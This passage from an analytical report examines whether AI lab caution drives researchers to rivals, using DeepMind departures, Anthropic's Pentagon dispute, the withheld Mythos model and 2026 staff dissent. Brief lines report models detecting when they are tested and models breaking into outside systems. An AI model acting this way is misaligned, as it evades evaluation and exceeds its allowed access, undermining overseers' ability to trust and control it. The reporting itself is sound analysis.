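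Some researchers left the established labs to start their own companies. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, DeepMind's chief scientist and a Google employee for 27 years, left with three prominent colleagues to start Discovery Loop. David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, had already founded Ineffable Intelligence, which investors valued at $5.1 billion. A new company can offer researchers this famous both money and control, a combination no existing lab can easily match.

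Three current and two former DeepMind employees told Nolan that the departures were due to cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft, pre-IPO shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, frustration with Google's place in the AI race, and falling morale. None of these reasons is about safety. The frustration with Google's place favors the talent-flight argument, because it suggests that some researchers leave a lab when they think it is falling behind. But Google fell behind while trying to catch up, so this isn't evidence of how researchers would react to a deliberate slowdown they agreed with.

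Other staff disliked DeepMind's shift from research to products. A former engineer said that people who had joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had also introduced a stricter internal review and a six-month delay for some important papers on generative AI, partly to keep competitors from using its research. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, noted that DeepMind's hiring problems coincided with the stricter rules. Sauermann and Roach's surveys show that some scientists would give up a lot of money to publish, so the rules could well have driven people out.

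But the wish to publish can't explain every move to Anthropic, which said in 2023 that it generally kept its own capabilities research secret. A capabilities researcher who wanted to publish would have gained little by going there. That motive better explains moves by people who study safety and security.

In March 2025, Nicholas Carlini, who studies how to attack and defend AI systems, explained on his website why he was leaving DeepMind after seven years to join Anthropic. He disagreed with DeepMind's leaders about publishing security and privacy research, and he thought people at Anthropic cared about the same safety problems he did and would let him work on them. He planned to stay for a year.

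Carlini's reasons for moving combine caution, autonomy and publication, and it's hard to say which mattered most. For someone in his field, a lab that takes the risks seriously also offers more freedom. His case is good support for the claim that caution attracts safety-minded researchers. But his reasons differ from those the five DeepMind employees gave Nolan, which suggests that a single total for moves from DeepMind to Anthropic includes people who left for quite different reasons.

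### Is DeepMind really shrinking?

DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures could have fallen from 12:1 to 2:1 just because it hired fewer people, without any rise in the departure rate. If 7% of staff leave each year, the fall in the ratio means that annual staff growth slowed from 77% to 7%.

The starting ratio of 12:1 may also be too high. Google merged Google Brain, another of its AI labs, into DeepMind in April 2023, at the start of the quarter for which Zeki reports that ratio. If Zeki counted people who came from Brain as new arrivals, the merger would have inflated the ratio.

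DeepMind probably has a growing number of specialists in language models and in systems that handle images or sound as well as text, although Nolan also reports a net loss of them. They made up 19.2% of the people who left in the past year and only 15.6% of those who joined, but DeepMind was hiring about twice as many people as it lost. If it hired 200 people and lost 100, it would have hired about 31 of these specialists and lost about 19. Their share of the staff may still be falling.

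The same caution applies to AlphaFold2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Of the 29 named authors on its 2021 paper, 13 have left and 55% are still at DeepMind after about five years. SignalFire's study of engineers at large technology companies found that about 52% were still with their employer after four years. AlphaFold2's authors were established staff when the paper came out, so they might have been expected to stay longer than new hires, but losing 13 of them in five years isn't an exodus. Meta did much worse, keeping only three of the 14 authors on a 2023 paper about its Llama model.

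These figures don't show that DeepMind is doing well. According to Nolan, it made 49% of the research and advanced engineering hires that Zeki counted across Europe, Africa and the Middle East in 2022–23, but only 18.6% of them in 2025–26. It is also losing some of its best people. A lab can gain staff and still get worse if the people who leave are much better than those who arrive, and neither firm's ratios measure how good those people are.

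### Finding the safety-minded researchers

Neither SignalFire nor Zeki can identify safety-minded researchers. SignalFire's retention rates include everyone at a lab, from researchers to accountants. Zeki's count comes closer, but it combines people who make models safer with people who make them more powerful. It also leaves out managers, executives and non-technical staff, so it probably excludes policy workers such as Miles Brundage and team leaders such as Jan Leike.

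Job titles aren't enough to identify safety-minded people, since capabilities researchers can be safety-minded and someone may take a safety job because the problems are interesting. To measure where safety-minded people move, a researcher would have to ask a large group about their views before any of them changed jobs, then follow them for several years.

Without such a study, a large movement of safety staff could go almost unnoticed. Kokotajlo estimates that OpenAI lost about 14 of its AGI safety staff in 2024, less than 2% of the company even at its size in late 2023. Nearly half the safety staff could leave and OpenAI's overall retention rate would hardly change. Because the teams that work on long-term safety are small, Anthropic's much lower attrition must also depend mostly on people outside them. Many of those people may care about safety too, but the datasets don't measure that.

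Anthropic reportedly tests job candidates' commitment to its mission by asking how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. According to Fore, Amodei was worried that the huge financial rewards would make it harder to keep people who are committed to the mission. One candidate admitted they would not be happy to lose the money. Anthropic hasn't published the answers, and they might be hard to trust, since some candidates reportedly spend more than $4,000 on private coaching for its interviews.

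## Restraint with a price: the Pentagon dispute and the withheld Mythos model

Early in 2026, Anthropic made two decisions that could have cost it a great deal of money. In February it refused to let the US military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In April it withheld its new Mythos model from general release. Well-known researchers kept joining the company, but they mostly gave reasons other than these decisions, and Anthropic kept building stronger models throughout.

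### The two uses Anthropic ruled out

Anthropic had no general objection to military work. Amodei (2026) writes in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that it was the first frontier lab to put its models on the government's classified networks. National security agencies used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. But Anthropic wanted to keep two uses out of its contracts, which had never included them.

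One was mass surveillance of people in the United States. Amodei wrote that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could combine these into a full picture of anyone's life. The other was fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human. Amodei thought such weapons might eventually be critical to national defense, but said current models weren't reliable enough to run them. He had offered to help the Pentagon improve reliability, but it hadn't accepted.

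The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in either use but wanted AI for "all lawful purposes". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that officials gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to drop its objections. If it didn't, they might blacklist the company from defense work and force it to hand over the technology. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a security risk and the other that it was essential to security. He refused the day before the deadline.

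Both sides said they didn't want Claude used in these ways now, so the dispute was largely about who would have the final say. It is also an imperfect test of whether caution attracts researchers, because Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was partly about unreliable AI, but his objection to surveillance was about civil liberties. An employer's stance on surveillance might attract researchers who dismiss fears of losing control of AI, and might not sway those who mainly have that fear.

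### The blacklisting and the courts

President Trump then said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. In early March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. Amodei said the government had never before applied that label to an American company.

Hegseth made the two designations under different laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. According to a brief by Anthropic (2026), a federal court in California temporarily blocked one of them on March 26. On April 8 the federal appeals court in Washington declined to block the other but agreed that the case needed a speedy decision, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026).

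The final rulings also differed. In August the California judge, Rita Lin, found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. Lin struck down the designation and blocked both Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order barring military contractors from doing any business with the company. On September 25 the Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. That designation bars the military and its contractors from using Claude.

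The majority held that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's support for regulating AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, adds that the judges noted several occasions when Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing what government users asked. Amodei had written that, as far as Anthropic knew, its two exceptions had never held up the military's use of its models. Both statements could be true, because Claude has restrictions beyond those two exceptions.

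On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### What the refusal cost

In March, Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, told a court that hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 revenue from Pentagon work might be at risk. Rao thought the total could reach "multiple billions of dollars" if the government's actions drove away other customers, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Anthropic was suing the government, so it had reason to stress the damage. But an outside analyst, Dan Ives of Wedbush, also predicted harm, telling Fortune (2026) that businesses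 would now put "pencils down" on projects with Anthropic.

These were large sums for the company at the time. Particle News puts its annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) at about $14 billion in February. Losing even $2 billion would have cut that by a seventh.

Anthropic's revenue still rose during this period. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) reports $4.8 billion for the first quarter, and revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third. Mowshowitz gives the third-quarter figure as a 45% increase over three months, which implies about $11.6 billion in the second quarter and a total of roughly $33 billion by the end of September. The hundreds of millions from Pentagon work would be less than 3% of that total. Growth slowed in the third quarter, but Mowshowitz attributes this mainly to Anthropic's models, which had fallen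 behind in practical use while OpenAI released an impressive one.

The dispute could still have been expensive. Rao was predicting a loss compared with what Anthropic would otherwise have earned, and a company can lose billions in that sense while its sales triple. Anthropic still says it lost billions. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* that the company's prospectus also warns investors of "significant reputational harm" however the case ends.

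There are several reasons to think the loss was smaller than Rao feared:

- **The courts stepped in early.** Rao's forecast assumed that the government's actions would stand, but Lin blocked some of them within the month.
- **Anthropic was short of computing power.** According to Particle News, demand was growing so fast that the company had to rent a large data center tied to Elon Musk's operations. If a company can't serve everyone who wants its product, it loses less when one customer leaves, because it can sell the same capacity to another.
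- **The publicity helped.** On February 28, the day after the deadline, Claude overtook ChatGPT to become the top free app on Apple's US rankings, according to an article reposted by LightSource.

The timing of each hire therefore matters. Someone who joined Anthropic in early March did so when its finance chief thought the damage might be "almost impossible to reverse". By June its valuation had risen sharply, and a new recruit took much less risk in backing its principles.

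### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April because it could be used to break into other people's software. Anintent quotes *Fortune*'s description of the model as "too good at hacking into software". A model that finds security flaws helps both attackers and defenders, but if everyone gets it at once, attackers can exploit a flaw before the software's owner repairs it. Anthropic therefore set up Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access to Mythos so they could find and fix flaws in important software first.

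Hegseth had blacklisted the company the month before this decision, so the Pentagon dispute can't have grown out of it, although Anintent suggests it did.

Anthropic presumably lost some sales, and perhaps some market share, by withholding Mythos. The amount is hard to estimate. Computing power was scarce, and Mythos would have needed chips that Anthropic was already using to serve paying customers, so the company may have given up less money than a lab with chips to spare would have.

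Anthropic also gained some standing. Governments took notice, and Claudia Plattner, who heads Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, responded to Mythos by calling for a German AI safety institute. Some people suspected a publicity stunt ahead of Anthropic's share sale. The company could have been sincerely worried about hackers and also benefited from saying publicly that its model was too powerful to sell.

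Glasswing also makes withholding Mythos a milder restraint than Google's in 2021. Google refused Shazeer even a limited release, whereas the researchers behind Mythos could see outside organizations using their model on real problems within weeks, though some of them may have wanted wider use. Anthropic could also start on its next model while it decided who should have access to Mythos.

Anthropic soon lost sole control over wider access. In June a government order affected both Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. In *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, Roytburg (2026) treated the government's power over the company's models as a risk to its revenue. Fable was one of Anthropic's commercial products by the third quarter. Only the April decision is clearly a case of a lab choosing to hold back, so any count of the months Mythos was restricted should exclude any time the government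 was responsible for.

### Letters from Google and OpenAI

Many employees of Anthropic's competitors supported it in the Pentagon dispute. Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided," asking their companies' leaders to refuse the same two uses. The Decoder initially counted 175 signers from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google. By March 10 there were nearly 900, according to Fortune (2026). More than 100 of Google's AI employees also wrote separately to Jeff Dean, then the company's chief scientist. When Anthropic sued, staff from rival labs filed a brief supporting it in a personal capacity.

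These numbers show that many people at less cautious labs agreed with Anthropic on this issue, but they are weak evidence of how many would move there. The signers were asking their own employers to behave like Anthropic, and if their employers had agreed, they would have had less reason to leave.

OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon and said it contained the same limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons that Anthropic had demanded. But OpenAI also accepted the phrase "all lawful use", which leaves room for interpretation, as The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026) explains. An employee who wanted to believe that OpenAI had insisted on those limits could find support in the company's statements.

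### Who moved, and why

Caitlin Kalinowski is the clearest example of someone who quit over the dispute. She had worked on hardware at OpenAI since November 2024 and resigned in March over its Pentagon contract. She wrote that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal weapons without human authorization "deserved more deliberation than they got". The Nightly's *OpenAI hardware chief Caitlin Kalinowski resigns over Pentagon AI deal* reports that she expressed "deep respect" for Altman and called her objection a governance concern, because OpenAI had announced the deal "without the guardrails defined".

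Kalinowski's resignation shows that a lab can lose someone by exercising too little restraint, but the talent-flight argument is about a different kind of employee. After early reports described her as OpenAI's robotics chief, the company said she was responsible for hardware and operations within that division and was not a researcher. She also didn't announce a move to Anthropic.

Max Schwarzer, who was a vice president of research at OpenAI, is more relevant. In the first days of March, as the government was blacklisting Anthropic, he announced that he was going there to work on reinforcement learning, a way of training models by rewarding good results. Labs rely on it to make models more capable. Schwarzer said he was looking forward to supporting his friends at Anthropic "at this important time" and praised the company's "talent, research taste and values" (exchange4media, *OpenAI’s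 VP of Research Max Schwarzer joins Anthropic*, 2026).

Schwarzer's move may have been a comment on the Pentagon dispute, but he didn't mention it. He said he had wanted to return to technical research for some time, and that many of the people he most trusted had joined Anthropic over the last couple of years. A senior executive usually takes more than a few days to change jobs, so he may well have decided before Amodei refused. Still, his move shows that at least one leading capabilities researcher was willing to join Anthropic despite the threat that it would lose billions of dollars.

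Three other prominent people announced in May and June that they were joining Anthropic. The table lists them with Kalinowski and Schwarzer, and a dash means the reason is unclear.

| Person | Announced | From | To | Reasons given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caitlin Kalinowski | March | OpenAI, hardware | — | OpenAI's Pentagon contract |
| Max Schwarzer | March | OpenAI, vice president of research | Anthropic, reinforcement learning | Return to research; trusted colleagues; "values" |
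| Andrej Karpathy | May 19 | Independent teaching work | Anthropic, pre-training | Return to research at a formative time |
| Clive Chan | June 6 | OpenAI, custom chips | Anthropic | Talent, values and ambition; a new challenge |
| John Jumper | June 18 | Google DeepMind, vice president | Anthropic | — |

Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI and later led Tesla's AI work. He wrote that the next few years would be "especially formative" and that he was excited to "get back to R&D", but he did not give safety as a reason for joining Anthropic. According to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026), he joined the group that carries out pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model gets most of its knowledge, and was to help start a team that uses Claude to speed up that research. Anthropic hired him to help it build new models faster about six weeks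 after it withheld one for being too dangerous.

Chan was the second person OpenAI hired for its custom chip program. According to Pulse 2.0 (2026), he said Anthropic's talent, values and ambition had impressed him and that he wanted to "climb a new mountain from the bottom again". "Values" could include caution, but Chan didn't say so, and people who change jobs often praise their new employer's values.

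Jumper announced his move the day after Shazeer announced his. He said he would take some time to recharge before starting, according to The Next Web's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*, but that doesn't explain why he chose Anthropic. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* reports that DeepMind has since dissolved the team behind AlphaFold, his best-known work. He may have expected this, or DeepMind may have broken up the team partly because he left.

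Chan and Jumper both announced their moves shortly after Anthropic said it had confidentially filed to go public, so shares may have helped attract them.

### People who went the other way

A list of famous recruits leaves out everyone who left Anthropic during the same months. The staffing data suggest that 7% to 11% of its staff leave each year. At that rate, a company of about 2,500 people would lose roughly 30 to 45 in May and June together. Some of those who left presumably went to rivals.

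We can't tell from the famous arrivals whether departures from Anthropic rose or fell after the Pentagon dispute or the Mythos decision. To measure the effect of either, we would need monthly departure counts from before and after it.

Even a steady rate would have a fairly simple explanation. Neither decision took away anything that capabilities researchers at Anthropic would obviously miss. Their projects continued, they could still get computing power, and their shares were worth much more by June than in February. In the stay condition, expected equity went up, while the mission premium probably rose for people who admired the company's stand and stayed about the same for everyone else. The two cases are good evidence that a lab can turn down a government contract and delay a release without becoming unattractive to top researchers, at least while it is growing this quickly. They don't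 show how the same people would react if Anthropic stopped training stronger models.

Anthropic might also have lost staff if it had backed down. It later tried to reach a deal with the Pentagon, and Curi reports that the company's own researchers complicated the effort. If some of them would have quit over a bad deal, refusing hurt Anthropic less than the revenue forecasts alone suggest. OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's wording, and in March *Fortune* could name only one person who had left because of it. But Anthropic rejects candidates who don't share its mission, so its employees would probably have objected more strongly to backing down than OpenAI's did.

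## Dissent inside the labs in 2026

Some Anthropic staff thought the company was moving too fast, even though it had refused the Pentagon's terms and withheld Mythos. In 2026, people with that worry at several labs either quit or stayed and pressed their companies to change. Those who left often agreed with those who stayed about the danger.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, who was 27, had worked on pre-training at OpenAI and then, from May 2026, at Anthropic. On September 8, he announced on X that he had quit. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He also said he was leaving the industry, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

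He criticized OpenAI and Anthropic for different reasons, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Anthropic's staff, he said, understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that no rival would act as responsibly.

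Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors (*Scoop*, 2026). He told WIRED that the company was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI and wasn't currently cutting corners (Gonzales, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Quits*). But he worried about what it would do later, telling Axios, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He thought fear of OpenAI and China, which sometimes struck him as excessive, helped people justify pushing ahead. He also said models were becoming harder to monitor because they detect when someone is testing them.

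Anthropic lost Coxon even though he thought it was better than OpenAI. He judged it by what he believed the danger required, and even the most careful lab in the industry can fall short of that.

He also gave up money. Anthropic's employees have to stay six months before any of their shares vest, and Coxon left after four, while the company was preparing to go public. Most people who had decided to quit would probably have waited the extra two months. Coxon said that leaving early meant he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". His early departure is unusually good evidence of sincerity, though he didn't say how many shares he lost. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) notes a report that he had joined only in July. If that is right, his first shares were further from vesting and leaving cost him a little less.

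Coxon kept his OpenAI shares, which must have made quitting easier for him than it would be for someone in a first job. But he was still arguing against his own financial interest, because the measures he called for might include a temporary ban on making models more capable, which would presumably have reduced the value of those shares.

Of the usual staffing measures, only the arrivals-to-departures ratio would show both his arrival at Anthropic in May and his resignation in September. A flow ratio would count his move from OpenAI in Anthropic's favor but leave out his resignation, since he didn't join a rival. A two-year retention rate for the people Anthropic hired in 2026 won't be available until 2028.

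Coxon is a counterexample to the simplest form of the talent-flight argument. He was a capabilities researcher who left Anthropic because he thought it showed too little restraint, and he did not take his skills to a competitor. A pause might not have kept him at Anthropic, because it would have stopped the pre-training work he was there to do. But someone with his views would have been very unlikely to take that work to a faster rival.

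### Colleagues who agreed and stayed

Anthropic's alignment science lead, Evan Hubinger, replied publicly the next day. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, adding that people at the company "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to".

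Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, also supported much of what Coxon had written. Marks said that more senior employees were more concerned, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Neither Coxon nor his colleagues said that current products could end civilization. Queally (2026) reports a reply from an Anthropic employee who called the risk from present models low but worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems.

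Dario Amodei told CNN on September 13 that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed. The day before, he had publicly argued for slowing AI development, as PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) reports, but he wasn't proposing to halt training. paddo argues that Amodei therefore agreed with Coxon about the danger but not the remedy, which seems right. Coxon and Hubinger also differed mainly over the remedy. Both thought AI could kill everyone, but Hubinger apparently still believed that Anthropic was a good place to work on the problem.

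The same fear can raise or lower the mission premium in the stay condition. It makes a job at Anthropic more valuable to someone who thinks the company will reduce the risk, and less valuable to someone who thinks the company is adding to it. A survey that measured only how worried researchers were therefore wouldn't predict who would leave.

Coxon's first post had 169 million views by September 13, about 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024. paddo attributes the difference to the colleagues who confirmed Coxon's account in their replies. Skeptics pointed out that the *Wall Street Journal* had published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the posts appeared, so Coxon had clearly planned the publicity. But the planning doesn't explain why current Anthropic employees agreed with him.

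These employees could criticize their company openly, whereas people who left OpenAI had once risked losing their shares if they criticized it. An employer that tolerates such criticism may keep worried staff more easily, since they don't have to resign to speak out. The criticism also gives outsiders more reason to doubt that the company is being careful enough.

### Other departures from Anthropic

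Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, had left the company earlier that year than Coxon, in February, with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". According to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, Sharma didn't specify why he was leaving, but wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". That could be a complaint about Anthropic, about people in general, or both.

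Joe Benton, who went to the testing nonprofit METR in September, had called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", paddo reports. Benton may have moved for more positive reasons than Coxon, because at METR he can work on AI risk without helping to build the models. Zarkesh, another former employee, accused Anthropic in an open letter of coming to see faster progress as desirable.

Coxon explicitly resigned over safety, Sharma hinted at a conflict of values, and Benton's new job and public comments are only suggestive. These are also the cases that attracted attention. Anthropic probably loses a couple of hundred people a year, and most of them won't publish their reasons, so it is unclear whether many more left because they thought the company wasn't careful enough.

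Coxon and Benton both stopped working for AI developers, which makes sense for people dissatisfied with the large lab that has the best reputation for caution. An OpenAI employee with the same worries could move to Anthropic, but an Anthropic employee who wants to keep working on frontier models has few places to go that are more cautious. Anthropic can therefore lose safety-minded staff and still look very good in any comparison of moves between labs.

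Such losses do little to help competitors, but they may affect how a lab behaves. If the most worried people leave, the remaining staff will on average be more comfortable with the lab's pace. Coxon seems to have wanted his colleagues to resist that shift. Nolan says he called on others to follow his lead, but in the passage she quotes he asked researchers to "take this moment to call for different conditions", which they could do without resigning.

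### What the signers of "Pacing the Frontier" wanted

Coxon had tried that approach himself six weeks before he resigned, when he signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the statement that employees of several AI companies published on July 28. Hubinger and Amodei also signed it.

The signers asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that countries would need "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". One signer, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, wrote that countries would need a credible way to verify that others were keeping to an agreement.

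The signers wanted governments to be able to slow AI development if that became necessary. They did not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder points out. They also didn't ask their own employers to slow down first. Leo Gao, another OpenAI signer, argued that coordination was essential because nobody was willing to stop alone.

The request was moderate enough for people with different views to support it. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Vie McCoy, also of OpenAI, signed but wrote, "I'm not in favor of stopping". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI, thought the wording understated the danger. More explicit wording would probably have attracted fewer signatures.

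A signature is therefore weak evidence of how someone would respond if their own lab paused unilaterally. A signer might welcome the pause, or might think it would only help less careful rivals and leave for a lab that was still influential. The statement is better evidence that many employees would accept a coordinated pause, although their support would depend on the terms.

### Who signed

By the end of the first day, 1,134 people had signed: 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and a few from other companies. About a quarter signed anonymously. The total later rose to 1,386.

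Andrew Trask compared a slightly later count with the number of LinkedIn users who listed each company as their employer. Mowshowitz reproduces the figures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

| Employer | Share who signed | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

The shares are rough. LinkedIn's employee count for Anthropic is more than twice the roughly 2,500 given in other reports from that summer. If the lower number is more accurate, about a fifth of the company signed. LinkedIn's count for OpenAI may also be too high, in which case the comparison between the two companies would change less than the percentages. DeepMind's true share is probably below 1.9%, because the signers include people who work elsewhere in Google, such as a security chief in its cloud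 business.

Even so, Anthropic's employees were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's. Besley and Ghatak's model predicts something like this, with safety-minded workers gathering at the lab they think is most cautious. Official approval can't easily account for the whole difference, because both companies endorsed the statement. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But Anthropic's employees could see their chief executive's name near the top of the list, which must have made signing feel especially safe.

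This approval also means the statement was only partly dissent. An OpenAI employee who signed it disagreed with the race, but not necessarily with OpenAI's leaders.

More than half of the first-day signers, 601 people, worked somewhere other than Anthropic. They cared enough about the pace of AI to sign, yet hadn't moved to the lab with the strongest reputation for caution. Some may have stayed for their colleagues or their shares, and others may have thought they could do more good where they were. One of them, Joel Pobar, had reportedly gone from Anthropic to Meta in 2025, so someone can evidently move to a less cautious lab and still want governments to be able to slow it down.

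Jan Hendrik Kirchner, whose next job after leaving OpenAI in 2024 had been unclear, signed as an Anthropic employee. At least six of the 15 safety and governance staff who resigned from OpenAI that year have therefore worked at Anthropic.

The capabilities researchers who signed matter most to the talent-flight argument. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, signed, as did at least five people at the company who listed pre-training as their area of work. Geoff Penington of OpenAI commented that he used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training, and "right now I kind of wish it was harder". Others besides Coxon were building stronger models while worrying about how quickly they were improving.

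We can't tell how common such people are. Many signers gave their title as "member of technical staff", which could describe almost any job, and others worked in sales or recruiting. Mowshowitz says that far more than 4% of the best-known people signed. This fits Marks's remark that senior employees are more concerned, but Mowshowitz also thinks the organizers focused on prominent people. Most employees didn't sign, and some may never have been asked.

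### How much influence researchers have

A lab that can't replace a researcher has a strong reason to listen to them. The talent-flight argument also relies on researchers being scarce, but scarce researchers can push a company toward caution as well as away from it. In 2023 OpenAI's staff used the threat of leaving to bring back Altman. By 2026 some of them were using their influence to get the company to accept more regulation.

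Curi gives several examples of what dissenting employees may have achieved. After some researchers publicly criticized a pro-AI political group, Greg Brockman dropped a plan to give it another $25 million. Employees say they also helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to working with state lawmakers. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits.

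The OpenAI investor who told Curi that keeping top researchers requires putting safety first was probably thinking of events like these. Investors normally want companies to avoid costly rules, so the remark is stronger evidence than the same claim from a safety campaigner. But Curi's article doesn't name any researcher who had threatened to leave.

OpenAI gives a different explanation. A spokesperson said its policy positions were ultimately driven by what it saw in its own technology and how quickly it was advancing. Curi's sources said executives were also responding to public hostility toward AI and to recent safety incidents. Companies that expected some regulation had a reason to support rules they found acceptable. Researchers' influence, political pressure and self-interest all pushed companies in the same direction, so it's hard to say how much each contributed.

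One source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, while a White House official called the company an incredible partner. The complaint is some evidence that the researchers had influence, since the source disliked it. But someone frustrated by OpenAI's changing positions could easily overestimate how much its staff were responsible.

Open letters can increase this influence by showing employees how many colleagues share their views. Google and OpenAI staff stated this aim explicitly in their February letter on military AI, saying the government's attempt to divide the companies "only works if none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Management has to take several hundred unhappy employees more seriously than one researcher it can ignore or replace, even if none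 of them has threatened to quit.

### The limits of that influence

Most of the changes Curi describes are to lobbying and political spending, and they cost a lab much less than delaying a model would. The $25 million that Brockman decided not to donate is far less than the pay packages rivals had offered some individual researchers. Dropping the donation might have been a cheap way to keep people happy.

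There is less sign that staff pressure changed the pace of development. Nolan writes that, partly in response to the July statement, OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated models that had broken into outside systems. *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Fortune, describes a smaller measure, a pause in some evaluations. In either case, specific incidents prompted the investigations, and OpenAI was soon training again. On August 28, a month after "Pacing the Frontier", it began work on a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

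On October 1, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, saying they had broken the "deep level of trust" needed to keep its systems safe. Curi presents the dismissals as a sign of how much dissent the company would tolerate. But OpenAI's stated reason was the handling of information, and a company has to protect secrets whatever its employees think about AI risk. The dismissals might still make other critics more careful, especially if they can't tell how much they can disclose when speaking out.

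Researchers could also lose influence soon. If AI takes over much of their work, those who threaten to leave will have less leverage when they most want to slow development down.

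## A measured precedent: US limits on stem-cell research after 2001

No frontier AI lab has paused long enough for anyone to measure how its staff responded. But US biologists working on human embryonic stem cells spent more than seven years under a federal restriction, and several researchers studied how they responded. Many said they might move, but there is little sign that unusual numbers went abroad. Their research fell well behind for about three years and then largely caught up.

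### What the rule restricted

Embryonic stem cells can turn into any type of cell in the body, so they may eventually help treat many diseases. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. Extracting them normally destroys an embryo, which many people object to on moral grounds. The extracted cells can keep dividing for years, and biologists call the resulting supply a line.

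On August 9, 2001, President George W. Bush announced that federal money could pay for research on existing embryonic stem-cell lines, but not for making or studying new ones. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2001) quotes him describing the existing lines as ones "where the life and death decision has already been made". Scientists could still make and study new lines with private or state money, unless state law forbade it. The rule lasted until March 2009.

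In one sense the rule was generous. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) point out in *Growing Stem Cells* that the Clinton administration had invited grant applications in this field but never made a grant, so Bush was the first to fund it. But Clinton's guidelines would also have allowed grants for research on new lines made with private money, and scientists judged the rule against what they had expected.

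The policy was also stricter than it first looked. Bush had spoken of more than 60 lines, but Levine (2006), in *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research*, counted only 21 approved lines five years later. All 21 had grown on mouse cells, which complicated any use in patients. Scientists with federal grants who also wanted to study newer lines had to run a second, physically separate laboratory.

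### Job offers and plans to leave

Aaron Levine, then a doctoral student at Princeton, surveyed US stem-cell scientists in the fall of 2005 and got usable answers from 365 of the 1,033 he approached. A few months later he put similar questions to about 3,750 biomedical scientists who didn't use stem cells, and 1,029 replied.

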